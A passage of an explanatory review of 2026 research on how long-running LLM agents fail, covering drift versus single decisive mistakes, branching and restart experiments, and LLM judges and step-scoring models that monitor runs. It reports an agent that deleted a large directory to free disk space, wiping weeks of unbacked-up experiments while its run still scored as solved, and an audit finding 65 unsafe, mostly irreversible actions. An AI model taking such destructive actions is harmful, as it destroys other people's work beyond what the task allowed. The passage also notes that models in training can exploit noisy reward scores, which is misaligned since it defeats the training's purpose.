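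The two results are compatible because the histories differ. In the running-total task, the model sees wrong numbers, but it can ignore them because the dictionary and all the user's words are still in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues showed their models a complete but wrong argument about the problem the models had to solve. They measured its effect in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and they counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. When the prompt contained a wrong solution, the models' new solutions were closer to it than the ones they produced without it. An explicit warning that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

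An agent's history may contain either kind of material, depending on whether the harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning. Agents also can't ignore their histories as easily. A model can recompute a sum from its prompt, but a coding agent that ignores its record of past edits has to inspect the files again to find out what it did.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in chats where the user asks a question again after the assistant has answered it wrongly. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns cut accuracy by an average of 37%. No one in these chats pointed out the mistake, whereas an agent often gets an error message or a failed test. The results on newer models support the idea that past errors have a lasting effect, but none comes from repeating the running-total experiment,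 and all the models tested are now at least a generation old.

### How repetition feeds itself

Nam and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the models gave. They tested seven open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on difficult four-option science questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option put into the assistant's earlier turns. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about a third would match the planted one. After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of the mistakes matched it. For Gemma-2-9B, the entropy of its answers (a measure of how varied they are, with a maximum of 2 here) fell from 0.86 to zero, meaning it gave the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts.

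Repetition in the history can narrow what a model does next even when the repeated material is correct. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a working program in five earlier turns, its 50 attempts were all identical on three of five coding problems. This may be harmless when the program is finished, but when an agent needs to try something new, a history full of one action makes it more likely to repeat that action, and each repetition strengthens the pattern.

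Lauffer and colleagues give a long example in which a coding agent with 32 billion parameters tries to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The agent read two source files in blocks of about 50 lines, reached the end, and started again from the top. On its first pass through each file, it asked for lines beyond the end and got an error message. On its second pass through the first file, it asked for the correct range without first making the error. The agent had evidently learned something from the error in its history, but it kept rereading the same files.

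After 29 turns, the researchers handed the run to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude first read the two remaining blocks of the file, as the other model would have done. Then it identified the bug and wrote a script to reproduce it.

Such loops are common in this model's failures. GPT-5, as a judge, classified 58% of the failed runs that ended without a patch as stuck in a loop. The classification doesn't show what started the loops. Repeated text may have caused them, or the agent may have reread the files because it hadn't understood them the first time.

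### Measuring how far histories drift apart

Errors and loops are only part of what makes a derailed run unusual. Lauffer and colleagues compared the whole histories of student and expert runs to show that they diverge. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students had 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers picked 10 software problems at random and collected 50 runs per model.

They then passed the history at each turn through an embedding model that converts a text into a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so each history can be treated as a point in space, with similar histories close together. For each turn, they took groups of ten histories and fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each group. They compared every student group with every expert group and averaged the results.

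The measure they used is the Fréchet distance. If the student's cloud has centre $\mu_S$ and covariance $\Sigma_S$ (a table of how widely the points spread in each direction and how the directions vary together), and the expert's has $\mu_E$ and $\Sigma_E$, the standard formula is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

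The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in spread. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two clouds with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 have $d^2 = 9 + 1 = 10$.

The distance between student and expert dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The baseline distance, between random groups of the expert's own runs, stayed very low. This rules out the explanation that all histories drift apart as they get longer.

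Ten points are far too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions, because they vary in at most nine independent directions. The resulting noise tends to inflate the distance. It also affects the expert-to-expert baseline, where the distance was still low, so noise alone is unlikely to have caused the rise. It could still exaggerate the gap if the students' runs were more varied than the expert's.

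More seriously, the distance may reflect style rather than harm. The embedding depends on everything in the history, including phrasing and the order in which the agent opens files. A student that runs the tests before reading the code could end up far from the expert and still fix the bug. Each embedding also covers the whole history, so an early difference affects every later measurement, even if the student does nothing unusual again.

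The set of runs also changes over time, because agents that solve their problem stop while stuck ones continue. Many of the student runs still going at turn 40 may be stuck, in which case some of the late rise comes from which runs are left. It would help to know whether, at a given turn, the student runs furthest from the expert are also the most likely to fail.

### When an unfamiliar history does little harm

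Having the expert take over a student's run tests more directly whether an unusual history is harmful in itself. Lauffer and colleagues did this on a large scale to produce training data. The 32-billion-parameter student started each run, and Claude took over at a random point within the first 30 turns. The researchers didn't tell Claude that another model had taken the earlier steps, but they did rewrite the history in Claude's usual format.

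In one pass over 2,308 problems, 62.3% of these shared runs fixed the bug, compared with 36% of the runs that the student did alone. A strong model can evidently do good work from a weaker model's history, but it is less clear whether it does as well as it would from a clean start. The problems came from earlier Claude runs and were chosen because models were known to be able to solve them, so fresh Claude runs might well succeed more than 62.3% of the time.

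Models also often reach the right answer despite a single error in their own reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. In 45.3% of cases the model reached the right answer without remarking on the error, and in 26.9% it corrected the error explicitly. The error led to a wrong answer in the other 27.8%, or 43.0% under cruder, rule-based scoring. This is an easier test than continuing from a history with dozens of mistakes, because the model had already solved each problem and faced only one planted error.

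Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, offer a reason why unfamiliar text might do so little harm. They took mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, sampled more attempts to get one correct solution to each, and gave the model the beginning of that solution to continue. On the five problems they plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the given part included the key idea, and then jumped. The model could use text that it would almost never have written itself.

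The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train models only on continuing from such beginnings. The models also improved on the original problems with no beginning supplied. In one experiment, the model practised a problem while a related problem and its full solution were in the prompt. Afterwards it solved the related problem within four attempts 60% of the time, although it had never practised that problem and had become barely more likely to write out the solution it had been shown.

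Setlur and colleagues speculate that many different texts lead to similar internal states, because reasoning models often backtrack and correct themselves. Two histories could then be far apart, both as text and by the Fréchet measure, yet leave the model in much the same state. The experiments are consistent with this idea but don't confirm it, because they measured answers and probabilities, not internal states.

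The effect had limits even in mathematics. A Llama model learned about as much from beginnings written by a Qwen model as from its own. But when the training used mainly long excerpts from the Qwen solutions, little of the improvement carried over to the original problems, even after 800 rounds of training. All the excerpts came from correct solutions, so these experiments show how models handle unfamiliar but correct text. A derailed agent often has the reverse problem, because its history is in its own style but contains something false.

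## Whether runs fail at one step or by gradual drift

A run may fail because of one decisive mistake, or it may get worse gradually until it can no longer succeed. If one step caused the failure, a monitor should look for that step, and the remedy is to go back to just before it. If the damage builds up over many steps, none of them may look alarming, so the monitor needs a running measure of how the whole run is going.

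Success rates alone can't show whether runs fail at one step or by gradual drift, because a longer task gives an agent both more chances to make a fatal mistake and more time to drift. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, success fell only gradually as tasks became slightly longer, then dropped sharply past a certain length. Either pattern could explain this result. Two other studies from 2026 examined what happened within runs and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

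### The case for drift

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examines why a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets, which take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. The benchmark's public records contain three runs by each of 22 models on nearly every task. Of these 2,286 model-task pairs, 65.0% failed every time and 12.5% succeeded every time. The remaining 515 pairs (22.5%) had mixed outcomes.

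Lee compared successful and failed runs within the mixed pairs. The runs in each pair share a model and a task, so the difference in their outcomes has to come from what happened during the runs.

To describe what happened, Lee defined a typical route through each task. The consensus tool set $C$ contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. In the main analysis, the set for a given model leaves out all runs by models of the same family, so that a model's own habits can't influence the standard for judging it. If $T$ is the set of tools a run used, its adherence to the typical route is the Jaccard similarity

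$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|},$$

which is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

For example, one task asks the agent to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The consensus set has one tool that fetches structured data, one that writes a file, and one that declares the task finished. A run that uses exactly these tools gets a score of 1. A run that uses only the data fetcher and a web-page reader gets 1/4, because the two sets contain four different tools and share one.

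Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077, from the 488 pairs with enough data). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-percentage-point higher chance of success. But in about 40% of the pairs, successful runs were no closer to the consensus than failed ones.

The argument for drift rests mainly on when this gap appears. Lee measured it at five points in the run:

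| Share of the run completed | Adherence gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | +0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | +0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | +0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | +0.039 | below 0.0001 |

The final gap is smaller than 0.060 because this test used fewer pairs and left out very short runs. There was no statistically significant gap through the first half of the run. Lee argues that the gap should have been visible from the start if an early wrong turn caused most failures.

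Off-path calls, meaning calls to tools outside the consensus set, also tended to follow one another. One off-path call raised the probability that the next would be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. This estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compares calls within the same run, so it isn't just due to some runs being off-path throughout. Lee concludes that small deviations lead to further deviations until the run fails.

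If that is right, a monitor could catch drifting runs before they fail. Lee imagines one that checks how closely each run has followed the typical route when it is 75% complete, then restarts the lowest-scoring third. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. However, Lee did not restart any runs. The estimate comes from a regression and assumes that restarted runs would follow the typical route as closely as successful runs do.

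That assumption is optimistic, because a restarted run is another attempt by the same model. Across the mixed pairs, 763 of 1,545 attempts (49.4%) succeeded. If restarted runs succeeded only at that rate, about half of the predicted gain would disappear. The 75% point would also be hard for a live monitor to detect, because a run's length isn't known until it ends.

### The case for a first mistake

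Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that a long run typically derails at a single step and that the damage carries into later steps. They analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 command-line tasks from TerminalBench (which they call computer use), 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data.

Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions: the agent committed to a thought or action rather than just reading something, the step was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. The last condition can't mean that the task became impossible, because some agents went on to solve it. Two annotators worked independently and agreed substantially on where the first mistake was, with a Cohen's kappa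 of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% for software repairs but only 19% for command-line tasks, which made up nearly three quarters of the collection. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent's own reasoning missed. They describe their findings on recovery as directional because they are based on smaller samples.

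They also used language models to sort 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which start a new problem, and cascading faults, which follow from an earlier one. If an agent misdiagnoses a bug and then writes a patch that can't work, the diagnosis is the root fault and the patch is a cascading one. Reasoning errors were less common than faulty actions such as invalid commands (10.8% of all mistakes versus 45.1%), but they were more often root faults (69% versus 35%).

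The share of mistakes classified as root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. If the classification is right, most late mistakes are consequences of earlier ones. Two language models agreed on the classification only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.64.

In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

Some runs passed even though the agent did serious damage. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. This wiped out an experiment that had no backup and had taken weeks of computing time. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

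The deleted experiment is a very clear case of a single disastrous step, but it wouldn't count as a failure in either study's main analysis, because both define failure by the final result. A record of tool names wouldn't reveal the deletion either, since an agent can use the same command-line tool to delete a directory and to list its contents.

Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. They left these runs out of their first-mistake analyses, including the calculation of the 30.5% recovery rate. Their data therefore support the first-mistake account for just over half of failures and something closer to drift for the rest.

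### Short bursts of errors and lasting failure

The step labels from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to work out how long agents keep making mistakes once they start. Let $p$ be the probability that a step is wrong after a correct step, and $q$ the probability that it is wrong after a wrong one. A model with only these two probabilities is a two-state Markov chain, in which the next step depends on the current one and nothing earlier. The average length of a burst of errors and the long-run share of wrong steps are

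$$\text{average burst} = \frac{1}{1-q}, \qquad \text{share wrong} = \frac{p}{p + 1 - q}.$$

In software work, for instance, $q = 0.404$, so a burst lasts $1/0.596 \approx 1.7$ steps on average.

| | Software repair | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step ($p$) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step ($q$) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average burst of errors | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
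| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Bursts in a run of average length | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The average run has 28 steps in software repair and 33 in command-line tasks. The chain also implies that only about 1% of bursts in software repair and 7% in command-line tasks would last more than five steps.

Agents usually stop making new mistakes within two or three steps, yet 81% of the command-line runs with a first mistake end in failure. This is probably because later steps, though correct in themselves, build on a damaged file or a false belief, as in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues.

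Lee's figures suggest similarly short bursts of off-path calls rather than a steady drift away from the usual tools. If the 18.1% baseline is the off-path rate after an on-path call, the rate after an off-path call is about 41%, and the average burst lasts 1.7 calls.

The chain implies that about 89% of all steps in command-line work are correct. Of the failed command-line runs, 87.6% ended on a correct-looking step, roughly the rate expected from picking a step at random. In software repair, about 95% of steps are correct overall, but only 70.7% of failed runs ended on a correct-looking step, so the last step gives some warning there. A monitor that checked only the last step would still miss most failures in both domains.

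### What the two studies could have missed

Lee's measure records which tools the agent used but not what it did with them. Opening the wrong file uses the same tool as opening the right one, so a fatal mistake could leave adherence unchanged until the agent uses a different tool much later.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) matches web agents' successful and failed runs of the same task by the states they reached, and finds the last state they shared. For most agents, failed runs most often diverged by opening the wrong item's page, which accounted for 33% to 79% of cases depending on the agent. A record of tool names probably wouldn't show this. But any two runs that end differently must diverge somewhere, and the divergence alone doesn't show whether the failed run could still have recovered.

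The early gap in Lee's data may also be real but too small to detect. Halfway through the run, its 95% confidence interval is −0.002 to +0.026, which includes +0.015, the gap at the 75% mark that Lee treats as the first sign of drift.

More than half of the final gap appears in the last quarter of the run, and some of that could be a result of failure rather than a cause, because a stuck agent never gets to the tools that finish the task. In the GitHub example, the successful run took six steps. A failed run by the same model began identically, switched to fetching web pages at step 6, and made 32 more off-path calls without writing the file. Lee presents this as drift, but it could equally be one wrong turn followed by a loop. The missing file also lowered the run's adherence, because writing a file is in the consensus set.

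Lee also tested the idea of an early wrong turn by treating the first off-path call as an event and comparing runs where it came early with runs where it came late. This method, called difference-in-differences, requires the two groups to have followed parallel trends before the event. They had not, and the runs that deviated early already had adherence scores 0.158 lower. Lee takes this as a sign that these runs were already drifting. But because the parallel-trends requirement wasn't met, the test's result can't support either the single-step or the gradual-drift account.

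Part of that 0.158 may come from how runs are scored. Until its first off-path call, a run can lose points only for consensus tools it hasn't used yet, and a run that deviates early has had less time to use them. A simpler and more informative result from the same analysis is that the timing of the first off-path call had almost no correlation with success (−0.02). This is evidence against the idea that choosing an unusual tool early usually makes a run fail.

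Off-path calls clustered nearly as strongly in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so the clustering does not show that these calls do harm. An agent might need several calls to an uncommon tool to finish a legitimate part of the task.

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% in software work is hard to interpret for a different reason. Rahman and colleagues pooled the steps from all runs, and some runs may be much worse than others throughout. Suppose that a mistake never made the next one more likely, but that 8% of runs got half their steps wrong while the other 92% got 1% wrong. If all runs were equally long, a step would be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 40.8% of the time after a wrong one, which is very close to what they found.

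Some mistakes surely cause others, as in the flight search, but these two percentages can't show how many. Lee's comparison within runs is better in this respect. This objection doesn't apply to the average burst length, which is essentially the number of wrong steps divided by the number of bursts, whatever caused them.

People and models asked to find a first mistake may also report one even if it didn't matter. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model read 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents, and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs that already had human labels, this fault came at a median of 18% of the way through, and in 37 of them it came before the step that the human annotators had called decisive. Asking for the earliest fault biases the answer towards the start of the run. In 26 of the 95 runs, the model also recorded a second,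 independent fault that contributed to the failure, which suggests that those failures had no single turning point.

This objection is weaker against Rahman and colleagues, whose annotators could report that a run had no turning point and often did. But even a careful annotator can't tell from a finished run whether the agent would have succeeded without the mistake, because finding out requires running the agent again.

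### Restarting runs from the middle

In a branching experiment, researchers restore the agent's history and environment to an earlier point in a run, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. Repeating this at different points shows where its chance of success fell. Lee proposed such an experiment as future work, and Shen, Tang and colleagues have since run one on coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026).

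They define the value of a history $h_t$ as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left. The drop at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the total decline equals the starting rate. A decisive mistake would show up as one large drop, and gradual drift as many small ones. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest drop accounts for at least half of the total decline, and an erosion otherwise. They first smooth the curve of success chances so that it never rises, because random ups and downs would make every failure look like an erosion.

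Suppose an agent usually solves a task 60% of the time. If its chance of success falls from 60% to 20% at one step and later to zero, the largest drop is two thirds of the total decline, and the failure is a cliff. If it falls by 10 percentage points at each of six steps, the largest drop is one sixth of the total, and the failure is an erosion.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and worked on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers chose failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. They re-executed each run's recorded commands in a fresh container and discarded any run whose results didn't all match the originals. For the 47 remaining runs, they produced 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

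The first agent had 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. A second agent, with a smaller Qwen model, had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. On this definition, about two thirds of the failures were gradual.

But the erosions don't look much like the drift Lee describes. For the main agent, the largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, while the agent was still exploring the code. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Of the continuations from before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

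The step with the largest drop was a read in 81% of runs. Reads made up 75% of all steps, so they weren't especially dangerous, but few people would pick one out as the moment a run failed. Shen and colleagues suggest that what matters is often the conclusion the agent draws from a read. This could explain why Lee saw no clear gap in the first half of runs, since an agent's chances can collapse while it is still using the same tools as a successful agent. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

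The experiment also counts against the first-mistake account. Shen and colleagues had language models label the first mistake in each run using Rahman and colleagues' instructions, then measured the agent's chances of success immediately before and after each labelled step. Its chances did not fall at 64 of these 95 steps, or at 5 of 10 steps labelled by a human annotator. A mistake may not lower the agent's chances if the agent would usually recover from it.

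The split between cliffs and erosions is only approximate. Estimates are still noisy with 32 continuations on each side of a step, and in simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the correct step only 28% of the time. The cutoff of one half is also arbitrary. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the decline, which is below the cutoff but still far from gradual.

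Some of the erosion may come from the agent running out of steps. Each run had a limit of 100 steps, so a continuation from step 60 had only 40 left. For the main agent, 31% of continuations used up their remaining steps. When the researchers gave 10 of the runs the full step limit from each point, 8 kept the same classification. For the smaller agent, 58% of continuations ran out of steps, so its curves are weaker evidence of where the mistakes were.

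Like Lee's mixed pairs, the runs come from tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Only 21 of 150 tasks qualified for the main agent. When an agent never solves a task, its chances of success are zero from the start, so they cannot drop.

### Whether changing one step is enough

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether changing a single action could rescue a failed run. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. To avoid failures that were just bad luck, the researchers collected 62 in which the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task.

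Another language model read each failed run and proposed a replacement for one action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that action, substituted the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. When the most successful of the 13 models they tried proposed the replacements, the agent completed the task in 55.8% of continuations.

Some of those continuations might have succeeded without the change, so Canale and Soulis also restored each run to the same point and replayed the agent's original action. Subtracting the success rate of these control runs left an improvement of 51.3 percentage points. The control is important because agents often do better on a second try. When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, even though the original runs had all failed.

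Changing one action can rescue about half of these failures, which is more than would be expected if runs failed only by gradual drift. But the step where a run can be repaired may not be the step where it went wrong. In one 44-step run, the agent failed because its email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Looking up a particular order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none in the control. Either step could be called decisive, depending on when someone could intervene.

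Some failures may also need two mistakes to occur together. Fixing either one would then rescue the run, so blaming only one would be arbitrary. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the blame using Shapley values, which average each step's effect over the different orders in which the steps could be changed. In an artificial example where two steps jointly caused a failure, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step almost none. Shah validated the method on synthetic models with known answers, which are much simpler than a real agent's run.

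Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of restarting, which Lee had only estimated. For 30 failed runs, they found the earliest point where starting over looked at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They then restarted each task from scratch eight times, allowing only the steps that the original run had left at that point. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Based on earlier runs, the researchers had predicted a 45% success rate for restarting.

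The average restart came after seven steps, much earlier than the 75% mark that Lee proposed. Finding the restart points took hundreds of trial continuations per run, so a live monitor would need a method that takes far less computation to detect when an agent's chances of success have fallen.

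## Whether judges can find where a run went wrong

Having a judge read the record of a run takes far less compute than restarting the run hundreds of times. Developers may want the judge to detect that a run failed, or to locate the step where it first went wrong.

Research on reward models, which score the output of other models, makes the same distinction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write $p$ for a problem and $\tau = (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n)$ for the steps of a response. An outcome reward model gives the whole response one score, while a process reward model scores each step in light of the steps before it:

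$$r = R(p, \tau), \qquad r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i).$$

Debugging requires knowing which step went wrong, because a developer who knows only that a 40-step run failed still has 40 steps to search. Locating the mistake also helps with training, because a single low score for the whole run discourages the correct steps too. Choosing the best of several attempts at a task can work with whole-run scores alone, though step scores may improve the choice. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models, which score each step, are often better for choosing among multi-step answers if those scores are reliable. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because step scores tend to be noisy and the model in training can learn to exploit the noise.

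### Six judges on TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark to test both abilities. It contains 600 software repair runs (306 failed), 721 command-line runs (541 failed) and 102 runs analysing biological data (38 failed). Human annotators labelled the first mistakes, and they agreed slightly more on whether a run had failed (a kappa of 0.77) than on where it first went wrong.

The judge reads the task and the numbered steps, then returns the number of the step with the earliest mistake, or −1 if it finds none. The table shows how often six general-purpose models named the right step in failed runs, and how often they came within three steps of it.

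| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within three | Command line, exact | Command line, within three | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
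| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

Judges score higher with a three-step tolerance, but the tolerance also makes guessing easier. This weakens Rahman and colleagues' interpretation that the higher scores suggest judges sense roughly where a run derails. In a 28-step run, about the average length of the failed software runs, a random guess picks the exact step of a randomly placed mistake 3.6% of the time and comes within three steps of it 23% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro is thus about seven times as accurate as guessing on the exact measure, but only about twice as accurate with the tolerance.

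Claude Opus 4.6 came last on software mainly because it often returned −1. It flagged a mistake in only 97 of the 306 failed runs and named the right step in 22 of those, or 23%. GPT-5.5 flagged a mistake in 251 and named the right step in 67, or 27%. When they flagged a mistake, the two models were about equally good at naming the right step, although their overall scores differ by a factor of three.

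### Opposite biases in detection

Rahman and colleagues measured detection by recall, the share of failed runs that a judge flags, and precision, the share of flagged runs that failed. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 82.0% and a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 31.7% and a precision of 66.0%. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 161 of the 294 correct runs, and Claude wrongly flagged 50.

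A developer using GPT-5.5 as the judge would spend much of their time investigating runs with nothing wrong, and one using Claude would miss two thirds of the failures. If the judge supplied the reward, training would penalize good work with GPT-5.5 and reward bad work with Claude.

The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is the usual way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$. The best F1 scores were 69.9% on software, 88.2% on command-line tasks and 80.0% on science. These are much higher than the scores for exact location, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that detection is far easier.

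The comparison flatters the judges, because F1 depends on how many of the runs failed. A judge that flagged every run without reading it would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of failures:

| Domain | Share of runs that failed | F1 from flagging every run | Best judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 51% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 75% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
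| Science | 37% | 54.3% | 80.0% |

On the two coding domains, even the best judge beat this by less than three percentage points, and on software the other five scored below it. Detection was clearly good only on the short science runs. On software, Claude had a detection rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, so judges' verdicts do carry some information about coding runs, but far less than an F1 of 88% suggests.

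### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Their training runs had human labels but no explanations, so they showed Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write an analysis that reached the same verdicts. They discarded any analysis that disagreed with a label and tried again. They first trained Scout to imitate these analyses on 1,904 software and command-line runs.

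In a second stage, reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of each run and training favoured those with above-average rewards. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that an analysis labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a failed run, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the analysis recognises that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise.

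The product matters because about nine in ten steps in the training data are correct. Suppose a 20-step run has four incorrect steps. Four possible analyses would score as follows:

| Analysis | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average of the two | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Finds two mistakes, one false alarm | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
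| Finds all four, four false alarms | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If the reward were an average, Scout could earn half of it on every failed run without reading the run. Requiring a perfect match would give all four analyses zero, so training could not distinguish them. The product fixes both problems, but it is zero until an analysis finds at least one real mistake. The extra 0.3 gives Scout some reward for suspecting a failed run before it can find the mistake.

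For a run with no mistakes, Scout gets the full reward if it marks every step as correct and no reward if it raises even one false alarm. This counters the over-flagging seen in GPT-5.5. However, the formula gives no extra weight to the first mistake. In the example, finding the last two mistakes gets the same reward as finding the first two.

On held-out runs, Scout located first mistakes far better than the general-purpose judges, and the skill carried over to science runs, which it had not trained on. This suggests that models can learn to locate mistakes without being very large. But the science test had only 38 failed runs, averaging about 12 steps, so it provides little evidence about long runs in an unfamiliar domain.

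Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among finished attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with five attempts at each, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for one attempt by the best single agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent.

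The larger gain is seven or eight tasks. It is also evidence that Scout is better at detecting whether a run went wrong, rather than where, because Scout ranked the attempts only by its estimated probability that the whole run was correct.

### Step labels and longer runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that step labels help with selection. The benchmark has 1,000 runs on question answering, function calling and customer service, and humans labelled all 8,509 of the agent's steps. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

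In one experiment, judges chose among eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of research questions. Choosing the first attempt that DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode judged successful gave 56.6% correct answers. Using its step labels to choose among the attempts it judged successful raised this to 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the step labels raised the result only from 56.6% to 58.5%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gains would be four questions for DeepSeek and one for Gemini. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 77.4%, so the judges still passed over many correct attempts.

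Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, matched 81.6% of the human step labels but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. The gap arises partly because a judge can miss the first error and still label most steps correctly. If a 15-step run goes wrong at step 6 and never recovers, a judge that marks steps as wrong only from step 8 onward still labels 13 of the 15 correctly.

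Judges may pick a step after the first mistake because later steps can show stronger signs of failure than the mistake that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination." In the Delta flight search, the agent's first mistake was selecting the address bar, but typing an airport code into it one step later looks worse.

The judges' errors weren't only due to lateness. Fan and colleagues describe five common types:

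- A judge misses a small factual error or policy violation buried in a long text.
- It accepts flawed reasoning, such as an agent repeating a failed action without changing anything.
- It overlooks a badly formed tool call or the wrong choice of tool.
- It marks a correct step as wrong because it has imagined a rule that doesn't exist.
- It can't tell useful exploration from wasted effort.

Models tended to label too many steps as correct, especially neutral ones. The value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses what it found or doesn't.

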